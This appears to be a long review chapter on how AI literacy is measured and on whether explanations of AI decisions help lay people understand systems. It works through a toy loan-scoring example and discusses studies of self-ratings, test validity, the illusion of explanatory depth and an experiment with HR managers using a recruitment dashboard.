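Of these three abilities, 1 fits the first person best and −1 fits the second. Someone able enough to know the hard answer would rarely miss the easy one, so the second person probably guessed on the hard question. In practice, the software calculates with the whole range of abilities, and often with how common each one is. A real test would also need far more than three questions.

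Researchers differ over how to handle guessing. Hornberger and colleagues fixed the guessing parameter, c, at 0.25 for every question, while Markus and colleagues estimated it separately for each question and got values between 0 and 0.35. Jin and colleagues used a two-parameter model, which leaves c out. The chance of guessing correctly also depends on the question format. *Development of an AI literacy assessment for non-technical individuals* describes a test for US teachers made up mainly of true-or-false questions, which give a 50% chance of guessing correctly.

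Students can score below chance on a multiple-choice question. *From School AI Readiness to Student AI Literacy* (2026) reports results from more than 1.8 million vocational students who took a ten-question adaptation of GLAT. Only 8.2% got the hardest question right, while random guessing among its four options would give 25%. Most of the students must have found a wrong answer more convincing, either because they shared a misconception or because the question was badly written.

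A score from any of these models is relative to the people who took the test. A student at θ = 0 knows as much as the average student in the sample, which may or may not be enough to question a bank's decision. None of the four tests in the table has a pass mark that would show whether it is enough, and setting one would probably require evidence about what people at different scores can do.

### How well have researchers checked these instruments?

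Lintner's review included 22 studies of 16 instruments, the oldest from 2021. He rated them with COSMIN, a set of standards from medical research. Most scored well on whether their questions formed the groups that the developers expected and whether answers within a group were consistent. Few developers had tested whether people get similar scores when they retake the test, or whether scores rise after teaching. Nobody had tested whether an instrument worked equally well across cultures. Hornberger and colleagues' 2025 study began to do this, but only for three Western countries.

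COSMIN gives most weight to content validity, meaning that the questions are relevant, complete and understandable. To establish it, developers have to consult both experts and the people who will answer the questions. The developers of SNAIL and MAILS had not consulted lay people in this way. This matters because people may interpret the same statement differently. For example, in a statement about telling smart devices from other devices, one person may take "smart" to mean that a device contains AI and another that it connects to the internet.

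Lintner considered AILS the best-supported scale for the general public. The only performance test for that group was SAIL4ALL, in which people mark 56 statements as true or false. Most of its parts worked reasonably well, but in the part called "What can AI do?", the answers were not related to one another as they should have been. This may be because AI's abilities are so uneven that knowing one of its limits is a poor guide to whether a person knows another.

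Lintner carried out the review alone and searched two databases, so he may have missed some instruments. Jones's *On the Measurement of AI Literacy Among Students in Higher Education* has since reviewed the instruments for students. Performance tests have become more common since Lintner's search, with the addition of GLAT, AICOS and a test for teachers by Zhang and colleagues.

Developers of the newer tests have tried to show that scores relate to something outside the test. Markus and colleagues found that AICOS scores correlated at 0.58 with scores on 12 questions from two earlier tests, and at 0.42 with scores on a five-question quiz about computing and data science. People with a computer science background scored higher on AICOS than others, though by less than half a standard deviation. These results are good evidence that AICOS measures technical knowledge, but weaker evidence that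 a high scorer would be better at judging a chatbot's answer or a loan refusal.

Jin and colleagues had 83 students complete tasks with the help of a chatbot and found that GLAT scores predicted performance better than the students' own ratings of their skill with ChatGPT did. This is one small study by the test's developers, but it compares the two kinds of measure on tasks people might want to do.

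### Do self-ratings match test scores?

Carolus and Wienrich helped develop both MAILS, in which people rate their own AI literacy, and AICOS, which tests it. The 514 people who took AICOS also completed a short version of MAILS, and the correlation between the two scores was 0.04. A correlation of 1 would mean that the scores rose together perfectly, and 0 that they had no straight-line relationship. People's ratings of their own literacy were therefore almost useless for predicting their test scores.

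Zhang and colleagues found slightly more agreement between test scores and self-ratings among 288 Taiwanese teachers. The correlations between the parts of the test and the questionnaire ranged from 0.07 to 0.24, although both used the same framework. Even at 0.24, self-ratings account for only about 6% of the variation in test scores.

Measurement error explains some of the low correlations, since two imprecise measures can't correlate perfectly even if they measure the same thing. A standard correction, which divides the correlation by the square root of the product of the two reliabilities, raises Zhang and colleagues' highest figure from 0.24 to about 0.3 and the AICOS figure from 0.04 to 0.05. Differences in content may explain some more, because the full MAILS includes skills such as managing one's emotions, which a knowledge test does not cover. But the short version that Markus and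 colleagues used covers only using, understanding, detecting, evaluating and creating AI, and AI ethics, which are close to the subjects of AICOS.

Markus and colleagues had predicted the low correlation from research on other subjects, in which what people know and what they think they know are often barely related. They took it to show that AICOS measures something different from confidence. That is reasonable, but the result is a problem for anyone who uses MAILS to measure knowledge.

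Self-ratings can even rank groups in the wrong order. Hornberger and colleagues asked students to rate statements such as "I have a good understanding of the basic principles of AI". American students rated themselves higher than German students did, but the Germans scored about 0.6 higher on the ability scale after adjustments for age, gender, degree and subject. Hornberger and colleagues suggest that Americans may assess themselves more optimistically.

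None of this shows that most people are overconfident about their knowledge of AI. The students in the three countries rated themselves 3.8 out of 5 on average and got half the questions right, but there is no correct way to convert a self-rating into a number of right answers. Someone could reasonably say that she understands the basic principles and still miss a question about supervised learning.

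Zhang and colleagues found both overconfidence and underconfidence when they sorted the teachers into six groups by their pattern of scores. In one group, 43 teachers rated themselves highly but did worse on the test, while in another, 59 rated themselves low despite near-average results. Teachers were compared with each other, so an "overestimator" is someone who ranks higher in confidence than in knowledge. If every teacher had overestimated herself by the same amount, this method would have found no overconfidence.

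It is also unclear whether training makes people overconfident. Zhang and colleagues report in their results that overestimation appeared only among teachers who had already learned about AI, but in their discussion they call it milder in that group than among untrained teachers. These statements contradict each other, so the study does not settle the question.

The clearest evidence of overconfidence comes from narrower tasks. Lintner cites research in which people could not tell deepfakes (realistic fake recordings of real people) from genuine recordings, but were very confident that they could. These people were judging their own success at the task being tested. Studies of AI literacy could do the same by asking people how many questions they think they got right, which is different from asking how well they think they perform when they work with an AI tool.

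If people in an experiment rate their AI literacy higher after using an explanation interface, this is hardly any evidence that they know more, because the two measures do not agree. The same caution applies to Hönigsberg and colleagues' results, which also came from self-ratings.

### What the tests leave out

A knowledge test that suits a study of students may not cover what a loan applicant needs to understand. The clearest example is the role people play in AI. Two of the 28 questions in Hornberger and colleagues' long test are about human influence, and the 10-question version keeps one of them. AICOS and GLAT have no separate section on the subject, and among the four self-report scales, only Pinski and Benlian's has one.

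The limited evidence suggests few people have this knowledge. Only 27% of students answered the first question on human influence correctly, when guessing would give 25%. After correcting for guessing, about 3% knew the answer. On the second question, 52% were right, or 36% after the correction. These were university students, and more than a quarter had studied computer science, so the general public would probably do no better.

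The short test keeps only the first question. It helps to identify the strongest students, but nearly everyone else guesses the answer. A researcher who used the short test to find out whether an explanation had taught people about the human role would have to rely on this one hard question.

Better questions do not seem especially hard to write. For the toy bank, one might be: "Which of these did the training procedure set, rather than a person?" The options could be what counts as repaying, the lowest estimate at which the bank lends, the facts on the application form, and how many points each 10,000 of debt takes off. Only the last is correct. Someone who thinks the computer decides everything might pick the lowest estimate at which the bank lends, while someone who thinks programmers write every rule would have no good answer.

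The usual way of building a test may not suit such questions, however. Developers generally want every question to measure the same ability, so they drop those that correlate weakly with the rest. If people learn about data labelling from the news and about supervised learning from a course, knowledge of one will not strongly predict knowledge of the other, and the question about labelling may look like a bad one. A single score would also fail to show that an explanation had taught people only about thresholds. Researchers who want to detect such effects would do better to report the relevant questions separately.

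Multiple-choice tests also don't measure what people do. A person can know that chatbots make things up and still not check an answer. Markus and colleagues acknowledge that AICOS measures only knowledge, which is often a weak guide to behaviour, and suggest adding practical tasks.

Work-sample tests, in which people carry out a realistic task, are one possible solution. The paper on occupational tasks mentioned earlier uses this approach to measure AI literacy, and *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) covers the statistical foundations of such tests when people may use AI. If someone hands in an excellent report that a chatbot helped to write, an examiner has to work out how much that person contributed. This gets harder as the tools improve, because a person who adds nothing can still hand in good work. Such tests also do not suit the loan applicant, who has no tool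 to use.

### When the right answer changes

The right answers to questions about AI's limits change as those limits change. Lintner expected some questions in Hornberger and colleagues' first test to become obsolete, especially those on typical uses of AI. By then, Hornberger and colleagues had reworded 12 questions after the release of ChatGPT to make them less sensitive to new technology. Markus and colleagues expect to have to revise AICOS periodically.

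An out-of-date answer key does more harm than an ordinary bad question because it penalises the people who know most. Suppose a question from 2022 asks what only people can do, and the key gives "prove a new theorem". Someone who has followed the news since then will choose another option and lose the point, while someone who last read about AI in 2022 will get it. In the three-parameter model, the discrimination parameter a is then negative. With a = −0.5, b = 0 and c = 0.25, the chance of getting the point falls from 72% for a person at θ = −1 to 53% for a person at θ = 1.

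Researchers can look for this pattern when they give an old test to new people. Markus and colleagues found that at least one of their original 107 questions had a negative *a*, though that question may have been confusing rather than outdated. The method works only if most of the other questions are still sound, since the software uses them to estimate who is knowledgeable.

Hornberger and colleagues' question about where humans are superior to AI might already have been outdated when the students took the test in December 2023. Only 28% got it right, and the students' answers to it had little to do with how they did on the other questions. It may just have been hard, but it is the kind of question that progress in AI is most likely to make outdated. The short version of the test leaves it out and keeps the matching question about where AI is superior.

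Changing a test's questions makes it harder to compare results over time. Hornberger and colleagues conclude that students' AI literacy was about the same in 2023 as before ChatGPT, but the two groups of students answered partly different questions and came from different countries. If enough questions stay the same, researchers can use item response models to put the old and new versions of a test on a common scale.

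The alternative is to write questions that will not need revising. Hornberger and colleagues mostly ask about lasting principles, such as the difference between training data and test data. These questions allow fair comparisons between years, but someone could answer them all correctly without knowing that a chatbot may name the wrong candidates for their district.

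## Do explanations of an AI system's decisions help lay people understand it?

A test such as AICOS measures what people know about AI in general, while most experiments on explanations test whether people who see an explanation understand the one system it describes. Researchers ask people how well they think they understand the system (perceived understanding), ask them questions with checkable answers (objective understanding), or do both. An explanation can improve one kind of understanding without improving the other.

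### What it means to understand one system

*I Think I Get Your Point, AI!* (Chromik, Eiband and colleagues, 2021) uses a definition from earlier research, in which a person understands a model if she can see which inputs cause its outputs and predict how a change in the situation would change its decision. Researchers test this understanding with several kinds of question.

| Test | Question about the toy bank | Answer |
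| --- | --- | --- |
| Predict an output | Will the bank lend to someone who earns 60,000, owes 30,000 and has two years in the job? | Yes, with 12 − 9 + 2 = 5 points |
| Say what would change an output | Would the refused applicant get the loan if she owed only 10,000? | Yes, with 8 − 3 + 1 = 6 points |
| Answer a factual question | Does the model use the applicant's age? | No |
| Spot likely errors | Whose score is less reliable, a hospital nurse's or a self-employed plumber's? | The plumber's, because the bank's records include few self-employed borrowers |

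People can do well on one of these tests and badly on another. Someone with a list of the bank's points could predict every decision without knowing that the plumber's score is unreliable.

Buschmeier, Buhl and colleagues (2023), in *Forms of Understanding for XAI-Explanations*, distinguish comprehension (knowing that something is so) from "enabledness" (knowing how to do something). Both can be shallow or deep. An applicant with shallow comprehension knows that her debts counted against her, while one with deep comprehension knows how the three inputs combine. Shallow enabledness would let her follow advice to pay off 10,000 of debt. With deep enabledness, she could work out for herself that two more years in the job would also be enough. Buschmeier and colleagues add that people don't always need deep understanding, and that a long explanation can be annoying when a single fact would do.

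Most of the experiments test comprehension, and some test only a shallow kind, so they are weak evidence about whether an applicant could act on what she learned.

### The illusion of explanatory depth

People tend to think they understand how things work better than they do. Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil named this the illusion of explanatory depth in 2002, after finding that people lowered their ratings of their own understanding once they had to explain a device or apply what they knew. Other researchers have found the same illusion with bicycles, voting and mental disorders. The illusion is weaker for plain facts, such as the names of capital cities, because people can tell much more easily whether they know a fact than whether their account of how something works is complete. People who can name a system's parts often assume they know how the parts work together.

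An explanation of an AI system's output names some of the parts, so it might produce the same illusion. To test this, Chromik and colleagues asked people to imagine lending money through a website. A model used seven facts about each borrower to predict the risk that they would miss a payment. The model combined the votes of 100 decision trees (a random forest), so nobody could easily follow how it reached its predictions.

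Participants saw a table of 16 loan requests with the model's predictions. Red shading marked facts that raised a borrower's predicted risk, and blue shading marked facts that lowered it. Pointing at a cell showed the size of the effect. For one borrower, having three or more dependants lowered the risk by 7 percentage points from a starting value of 32%. Participants could also load other requests or invent a borrower and see the prediction.

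The effects in the table were Shapley values, which come from game theory and divide a result among the inputs that produced it. Suppose a model gives every borrower a risk of 20%, except that self-employed people in the countryside get 60%. To divide the extra 40 points for one of these borrowers, the method adds the two facts one at a time. If "self-employed" is added first, the risk doesn't change, and "countryside" then adds 40 points. In the reverse order, "self-employed" adds the 40. A fact's Shapley value is the average of what it adds over all the orders, so each fact gets 20 points. The two values add up to the right total, but a reader could easily conclude that self-employment always adds 20 points, when on its own it adds none.

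Chromik and colleagues ran the experiment with 40 people from a university mailing list, each supervised by video call, and 107 crowd workers who took part alone. Most said they had no practical knowledge of AI. Participants rated their understanding several times on a scale from 1 to 7, where 4 meant knowing which facts mattered most and 7 meant also knowing their exact effects and how those effects interact.

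| When people rated their understanding | University group | Crowd workers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| After seeing predictions without explanations | Not asked | 4.33 |
| After exploring the explanations | 4.60 | 4.75 |
| After describing in writing how the model behaves | 3.95 | 4.61 |
| After predicting the model's outputs | 4.10 | 4.63 |
| After seeing how many predictions were right | 3.73 | 3.64 |

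The crowd workers felt they understood more after seeing the explanations, although by then they had also spent longer with the model. The university group lowered their ratings after having to describe the model, as in the original research on the illusion. Describing it made little difference to the crowd workers' ratings. They spent less than seven minutes on it on average, while the university group spent almost eleven. Most of the crowd workers lowered their ratings only when they saw their results.

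Both groups did poorly. On average, the university group got 2.85 of the eight predictions right and the crowd workers got 2.66, compared with about 1.9 from guessing. A person who knew one answer and guessed the other seven would do about as well. However, participants' answers were closer to the model's predictions than random guesses would be.

Chromik and colleagues gave this test only after people had seen the explanations, so the experiment can't show whether the explanations improved their predictions. It also can't show exactly how much people overrated their understanding. Someone could deserve a 4 for knowing which facts mattered most and still fail to place a borrower's risk in the right 20-point range, as six of the eight questions required. The final drop in ratings may also partly reflect discouragement at a low score. Still, people had been fairly satisfied with their understanding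 even though they could predict very little of what the model would do.

Six members of the university group thought aloud as they worked, and their comments suggest what went wrong. Several built a rule from a few striking cases and missed another fact, such as gender, that also affected the prediction. Some assumed that increasing a factor must always move the risk in the same direction, and called the AI illogical when it did not. Mueller and colleagues describe similar behaviour in other kinds of learning, where people use arguments called "knowledge shields" to protect a simplified understanding from evidence against it.

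The procedure itself may be useful. Most participants agreed that it had helped them judge their own understanding (85% of the university group and 69% of the crowd workers). Chromik and colleagues suggest building something like it into explanation interfaces, so that users find out early that a system is more complicated than it looks.

### Reading more into an explanation than it contains

People can also understand an explanation correctly but draw conclusions that do not follow from it. The refused applicant might learn that "with an income of 50,000 you would have received the loan" and conclude that her income was the main problem. In fact, her income is exactly average for the bank's applicants, and her score was below average because of her debts and her short time in the job.

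Xuan, Small and colleagues (2024), in *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword*, tested how often this happens. They showed 200 people in the UK explanations of models that predicted whether someone was at high risk of a chronic disease. Of the participants, 79% said they knew nothing or almost nothing about machine learning. For each explanation, participants judged whether two statements were true, false or impossible to infer. The explanation settled one statement but did not cover the other.

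One explanation was a bar chart of how important each of seven medical measurements was to the model. A person could tell from the chart whether the model used all seven and relied most on glucose, but not whether a higher body mass index and more insulin would raise the predicted risk, because the bars did not show the direction of each measurement's effect.

People did fairly well on the statements that the explanations covered:

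- 85% were right about a map of how the prediction changed as two measurements varied.
- 68% were right about the bar chart.
- 53% were right about a counterfactual explanation.
- 50% were right when they saw the model itself, as a decision tree or an equation.

They did much worse on the other statements. "Cannot infer" was the right answer to four of the eight questions each person received, but people chose it less than twice on average. They did best with the counterfactuals, where 39% recognised that they could not infer the answer from the explanation, compared with the 33% expected from guessing among three answers. With the bar chart, people who misread it were more confident than those who recognised its limits.

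Some of these mistakes may come from prior knowledge rather than from misreading the chart. Anyone who has heard that obesity is linked to diabetes has good reason to think that a higher body mass index raises the predicted risk, whether or not the chart shows this. The instructions asked people to judge only from the explanation, but people find it hard to ignore what they already know. They may also avoid "cannot infer" because it feels like failing to answer.

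Xuan and colleagues conclude that the explanations people find easiest to understand are also the most misleading. They have weaker evidence for this than for their claim that people over-interpret explanations in general. Counterfactuals were hard to understand and misled fewer people, which fits the conclusion. But the tree and the equation were just as hard to understand, and in the main analysis people did not recognise the limits of these two significantly more often than the limits of the chart or the map.

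Designers could reduce the problem by stating what an explanation leaves out. For example, they could add a line under the bar chart explaining that the bars do not show whether a measurement raises or lowers the risk. Xuan and colleagues recommend making such limits explicit, but did not test whether doing so helps.

### Can explanations reveal a defect?

Lay people who use an AI system need to notice when something is wrong with it. In *The Illusion of Competence*, Sieker, Junker and colleagues (2024) deliberately gave systems a defect and tested whether explanations helped people find it. The systems answered questions about pictures and added a one-sentence explanation. For half of the items, the researchers removed the colour from the picture before giving it to the system. Participants always saw the picture in colour and did not know about the change.

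When a system was given one picture in colour, it answered that the season was summer "because the grass is green and the trees are casting shadows". Without the colours, it answered that the season was fall "because the trees are green and the grass is dry", although it could not have detected any green. Sieker and colleagues think such systems guess a likely colour from the context, since trees are usually green.

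Eighty people saw only the answers, and another 80 saw the answers with explanations. They rated from 1 to 5 how well the system recognised colours, shapes and materials, how well it understood the scene, and how competent it was overall. Every answer the system gave without colour information was wrong. Both groups gave these answers low ratings, but the group with explanations rated them higher. Averaged over the four combinations of system and picture set, the rating for recognising colours was 2.20 with explanations and 1.74 without, although the system had no colour information. The rating for overall competence was 2.05 with explanations and 1.71 without.

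The rating for shapes rose too, from 2.18 to 2.77, but it may have become more accurate, because removing the colour from a picture leaves the shapes. The gap between the ratings for shapes and colours also widened slightly, so the explanations may have helped people a little to locate the defect. Participants also had no chance to notice a pattern over time, because they saw a mixture of systems with and without colour.

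The main problem was that the systems had learned to write explanations from examples of good ones, so they produced plausible sentences whether or not these matched the input. Displaying the grey picture would have revealed the defect at once. The experiment is therefore good evidence that fluent explanations can hide a fault, but not evidence against explanations that accurately report a system's input.

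### Experiments in which explanations helped

Some of the best results come from a 2019 experiment by Cheng and colleagues on an algorithm for university admissions, which Xuan and colleagues summarise. People scored better on objective questions about the algorithm when they could explore its behaviour interactively or see its inner workings. Seeing the inner workings did not make them feel they understood more, possibly because there was so much to take in. This is the reverse of the illusion of explanatory depth, and a researcher who had only asked people to rate their own understanding would have missed the improvement.

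*Towards Human-centered Explainable AI* (2022), a survey of user studies, describes other studies in which explanations helped. Wang and Yin found that feature-importance and counterfactual explanations improved objective understanding. Alqaraawi and colleagues found a benefit from saliency maps, which highlight the parts of a picture that most affected a classifier's output.

Results for counterfactuals vary a great deal, and the number given may matter. Bove and colleagues, also cited by Xuan and colleagues, found that giving people several counterfactuals improved their understanding. The toy bank shows why this might happen. One counterfactual tells the applicant only that an income of 50,000 would have been enough. If the bank added that debts of 10,000 or three years in the job would also have been enough, she would know all three inputs and three ways to reach the cutoff. She would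 also be less likely to think that income was the only problem.

People may also benefit from an explanation that they find hard to understand. In *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions*, Cau and Spano (2025) had 288 people decide on eight loan requests with no AI, with an AI prediction alone, or with a prediction and one of four kinds of explanation. Participants found counterfactual explanations less understandable, yet made more accurate decisions with them. Feature-based explanations did not improve accuracy. These results are only indirect evidence of understanding, because a person can make a better loan decision by following the AI when it is right, without knowing how it works.

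Newer studies have not settled whether explanations help lay people understand AI systems, partly because some, such as *Can AI Help Explain AI?* from November 2026, still focus on perceived understanding. Given Chromik and colleagues' results, higher self-ratings are little reason to think people can predict a system's decisions any better.

The positive results may also not carry over to the systems people now use most. *Towards Human-centered Design of Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (Ma, 2024), a survey written in May 2022, found that most experiments used simple models and that few had tested explanations of complex ones on non-experts. A chatbot has billions of weights, so a person can't follow its inner workings the way they could follow an admissions formula.

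Participants in experiments read explanations because researchers ask them to. Beretta and Rinzivillo (2026), in *Not All Explanations Are Sought*, argue that people look for an explanation when they expect it to help them act, make them feel better or fit with what they care about. People may skip a list of a system's limitations because it would worry them, or ignore an explanation because they think they already understand the system. The paper contains no new data, but if its argument is right, an explanation that works in an experiment could still fail in a product because few people open it.

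### HR managers and a recruitment dashboard

Kalff and Simbeck directly tested whether people who know more about AI get more from explanations, which the results above do not show. Their participants were 410 human resources (HR) managers in Germany. They recreated part of a commercial recruitment tool that ranks job applicants. In the vendor's advertisement, the top candidate had an A grade but a much lower "skill match" than the candidates below, and nothing on the screen explained why.

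Every manager first judged the plain dashboard. Kalff and Simbeck then randomly assigned each of them to a second version with one kind of explanation:

- "Important features" marked the facts about a candidate that had influenced the result, without indicating how strongly.
- "What if?" gave counterfactuals.
- "Ranking criteria" described what the model generally considers important, which makes it a global explanation.

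The managers rated each dashboard on qualities such as trustworthiness, transparency and usefulness. They also answered "yes", "no" or "you can't tell" to five statements, such as "The person in second place has more suitable skills". Kalff and Simbeck measured AI literacy with 15 statements from SNAIL, the self-report scale, and divided the managers into groups with low (91 managers), medium (185) and high (134) literacy.

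All three explanations improved the ratings a little. The average rose from 3.10 to 3.31 with important features, from 2.81 to 3.10 with counterfactuals and from 2.85 to 3.11 with ranking criteria. The increases were statistically significant in the medium and high groups but not in the low group.

The number of correct answers out of five followed a different pattern:

| Explanation added | Low literacy | Medium literacy | High literacy |
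| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Important features | 2.70 to 2.48 | 2.75 to 2.95 | **1.98 to 3.35** |
| Counterfactuals | **2.93 to 2.36** | 2.59 to 2.32 | 2.29 to 2.55 |
| Ranking criteria | **2.73 to 2.17** | **2.68 to 2.20** | **2.48 to 2.04** |

The changes in bold are statistically significant. Ranking criteria lowered scores in every group, even though managers in the medium and high groups rated the dashboard better when it included them. Counterfactuals lowered scores in the low group. Important features were the only type of explanation that raised scores significantly, and they did so only in the high group.

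Kalff and Simbeck conclude that how much an explanation helps depends on the user's AI literacy. They think that counterfactuals are demanding because people have to reason about a situation that did not happen, and that the ranking criteria gave managers more detail than they could handle.

### How strong is the HR managers' evidence?

The group with the largest improvement in the table started from an unusually low score. Before seeing any explanation, the high-literacy managers in the important-features condition got 1.98 answers right, when guessing would give 1.67. The other two high-literacy groups saw the same plain dashboard and scored 2.29 and 2.48. Kalff and Simbeck call the result astonishing and suggest that chance differences between the groups may be responsible. A group that scores low by chance will usually score higher on a second test, even without an explanation.

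Chance is unlikely to explain the whole improvement. If these managers had started at about 2.4, like the other high-literacy groups, they would still have gained roughly 1 point instead of 1.4. Their final score of 3.35 was also the highest of any group with any explanation. Important features probably did help them, but by less than the measured 1.4 points.

Everyone saw the plain dashboard first, and nobody saw it twice, so tiredness or practice could have changed the second score. This makes it hard to tell whether ranking criteria damaged people's understanding. The order was the same for all three explanations, though, so it can't explain why their effects differed so much. The comparison between explanations is therefore more reliable than the comparison with no explanation.

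An added explanation can also change the right answer. One of the statements was "The data foundation is known". If a dashboard gives no information about data, the answer is presumably "no" or "you can't tell", but a list of ranking criteria might make someone hesitate. A manager could then score lower because the question had become harder, not because they understood less about the ranking.

The findings about the low group are weaker than they look. With 91 people split across three explanations, each result rests on about 30 managers. Their ratings of the dashboards rose by about 0.2 to 0.3 points, much the same as the average for everyone, so the lack of statistical significance may reflect the small numbers. Kalff and Simbeck report a separate test for each group, but showing that explanations help literate users more requires testing the difference between the groups' gains. They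 also made nine comparisons of correct answers. If explanations had no effect and the tests were independent, there would be a 37% chance that at least one would reach the usual 5% threshold. The decline with counterfactuals in the low group (p = 0.031) could easily be due to chance.

The experiment's biggest weakness is its measure of literacy. The managers rated themselves on statements such as "I can explain how AI applications make decisions", and such ratings are a poor guide to scores on knowledge tests. On the plain dashboard, people who rated themselves highly gave about 2.3 correct answers, against 2.8 in the low group. Kalff and Simbeck see this as a sign of overconfidence and recommend objective tests in future. The "high literacy" group may therefore be a group of confident people whose knowledge of AI varies. They might, for instance, have answered "yes" or "no" when the dashboard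 did not contain enough information to decide.

The five questions also tested whether managers could read the dashboard, not whether they could predict how the tool would rank a new applicant. Reading the dashboard is mostly shallow comprehension, in Buschmeier and colleagues' terms. A manager who misreads the screen may reject the wrong person, but reading it correctly is only a small part of understanding the system.

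### People with an AI background misread explanations too

*The Who in XAI* (Ehsan, Passi and colleagues, 2024) compared people with and without a background in AI. Participants watched three robots cross a field of rolling boulders and a river of lava to fetch food for stranded space explorers. The robots took the same steps but explained them differently. One gave reasons in ordinary language, another described its actions without giving reasons, and the third displayed the numbers that determined its actions.

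The numbers came from reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error how useful each action is in each situation. The robot takes the action with the highest number. If "left" has 0.8 and "forward" has 0.3, an observer can predict that the robot will go left, but she can't tell from the numbers whether it is avoiding a boulder or heading for a bridge.

People with and without an AI background both trusted the numbers more than was justified, though for different reasons, and those with an AI background were more prone to do so. People who work with AI are used to finding meaning in numbers, and Ehsan and colleagues warn that the mere presence of numbers might mislead them. Both groups also used the explanations in ways the researchers had not intended.

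This experiment measured how people perceived the robots, such as how intelligent or understandable they seemed, so it does not show which group could better predict what a robot would do. It is still evidence against the idea that knowing about AI protects people from misreading explanations. Together with the poor results of the confident HR managers on the plain dashboard, it suggests that some people with AI knowledge may be less careful because they expect to understand what they see.

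### Is AI literacy a precondition?

People can probably get some information from a well-chosen explanation without already having AI literacy. Most of Xuan and colleagues' participants said they knew next to nothing about machine learning, yet 85% correctly read the map of how a prediction changes. Their scores depended on their general education, while their self-rated knowledge of machine learning had no significant effect. However, few participants claimed much knowledge, so a modest effect would have been hard to detect.

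A weaker claim, that literacy helps people get more from an explanation, is more plausible. Ma's survey reports that experts often gain more from explanations than novices do, and the HR managers' results with important features suggest the same. Literacy might matter most for recognising what an explanation leaves out. Someone who knows that a model learns from past cases has a reason to ask about the data even when the explanation does not mention it. But Xuan and colleagues' results give no sign that self-rated knowledge of machine learning helped with this, and neither their study nor Kalff and Simbeck's used a performance test of AI literacy.

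Even with a better test, comparing people who already differ in literacy would leave some doubt about whether literacy itself made the difference, because literate people may also be better educated or more interested in the task. Researchers could avoid this problem by giving a random half of the participants a short lesson on how AI works, then showing an explanation to a random half of each group. Suppose people with neither the lesson nor the explanation scored 4 out of 10, those with only one of them scored 5, and those with both scored 8. The explanation would add one point without the lesson and three points with it, so literacy would make explanations more useful, but people could still benefit from them without it.

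## Can explanation tools teach people about AI in general?

Even that experiment would test people on only one system, and most people encounter many. Suppose that a month later, a letting agent turns the refused applicant down for a flat because a tenant-screening program scored her 41 out of 100. Knowing the bank's points won't help her, since the program may not use her income. But she could still use what she learned from the bank's explanations to work out that the program was probably trained on records of past tenants, that a person chose the pass mark, and that a wrong entry on her form might have lowered her score. Psychologists call this transfer, which means using what someone learned about one thing to deal with another. Without it, explanations could teach her a lot about the bank's system without improving her AI literacy.

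### What people learned from expert systems

In the 1980s, researchers began to ask whether people who work with an expert system pick up its expertise. This mattered to employers because staff who always follow a program's advice may never develop their own judgement.

Mueller and colleagues describe a 1987 experiment by the psychologists Dianne Berry and Donald Broadbent. Participants had to find out which factory was polluting a river by deciding which pollutants to test for. A program recommended tests, with explanations written by people. Some participants could also ask why the program recommended a particular test, and some had to explain the task aloud. Those who could ask why, and those who combined an explanation with talking aloud, still performed better when they later worked without help. Talking aloud helped people less if they had received no explanation.

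This is good evidence that explanations can teach, because the participants kept their advantage after the help ended. But they had learned how to trace pollution, the program's subject, and someone could become very good at that without knowing that the program worked by calculating probabilities.

The most dramatic result came from SHERLOCK, a tutoring system in which trainees practised finding faults in electronic circuits. In a 1995 evaluation by Gott, apprentices with three years' experience outperformed practitioners with ten years or more after training on SHERLOCK. About 25 hours of training was equivalent to four years on the job. Gott credited the realistic exercises and the chance to learn by doing, so it is hard to say how much the explanations contributed.

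Kulesza and colleagues came closer to teaching people about AI in 2012, with a program that recommended music and let users correct its choices. Participants who first received an explanation of how the recommender worked internally quickly formed a sound mental model of it, while those who received no explanation had not formed one after five days of use. Experience may still teach people something. In a 2007 study by Tullio and colleagues, people with no technical knowledge came to describe a system in terms of simple machine learning concepts as they used it. Both results concern people's understanding of the system they used, not of AI in general.

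People may not apply such knowledge to other systems without help. Mueller and colleagues note that psychologists have had limited success in demonstrating transfer between tasks in the laboratory. A common explanation is that people focus on superficial features. The tenant-screening program has different inputs and a different scale from the bank's model, and the applicant would have to see past these differences to notice that both compare a score with a threshold.

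People can also apply what they learn from an explanation too widely. Explanations encourage people to look for broad patterns, which can make exceptions harder to notice. After learning that the bank's model was trained on past loans, the applicant might assume that the letting agent's program was trained on past tenancies and ask about its training data. But the program could be a checklist that somebody typed in, with no training data.

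### Explanations with a lesson plan

If transfer rarely happens by itself, designers have to plan for it. Kawakami, Guerdan and colleagues (2022), in *Towards a Learner-Centered Explainable AI*, complain that researchers commonly invent an explanation technique first and find out afterwards whether it is useful to anyone. They recommend "backward design", a method from education in which teachers decide what students should be able to do before they plan any lessons. The toy bank could apply it in four steps:

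1. Choose an objective with the help of applicants, such as being able to spot a fact on the form that misrepresents one's circumstances.
2. Decide how to measure it, perhaps by giving people a made-up applicant's life story and form and counting how many find the mismatch.
3. Design an activity that teaches this, which may or may not involve an explanation of the model.
4. Look at the results and revise the activity, or the objective.

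The third step leaves open whether people need an explanation of the model at all, a doubt that Cortiñas-Lorenzo and Doherty share.

Kawakami and colleagues developed their ideas around a program used since 2016 in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, to help staff on a child maltreatment hotline decide which reports to prioritise. In earlier interviews, the researchers found that staff had little or no opportunity to learn about the program. Staff were concerned with whether a child was safe now, while the program predicted indirect signs of risk much further ahead, and staff were unsure how to combine the two.

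Kawakami and colleagues sketched two exercises. In one, staff would decide what to do about real past cases using the model's predictions and get immediate feedback. In the other, they would guess the model's score before seeing it. Both take longer than reading an explanation. Explanation interfaces are usually designed to inform people instantly and with minimal effort, but the researchers argue that some kinds of understanding need practice.

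The paper contains no results, and the researchers did not plan to build full training materials for this program. Their objectives also concern particular systems, so a hotline worker could learn to guess Allegheny's scores almost perfectly and be no better prepared for a tenant-screening program. But designers could use the same method with a more general objective, such as teaching people to ask what a program was trained to predict. That question would help both a hotline worker and the man who missed three loan payments after his operation and later caught up.

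Long and Magerko advise designers to reveal a system gradually by explaining only a few components at a time, letting people choose which ones to inspect, or reducing help as people learn. The bank might first show the applicant her score and the cutoff. She could click on the score to see the points, then on the points to see a description of the past loans they came from. Someone in a hurry could stop at the first screen.

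### The wrong moment to teach

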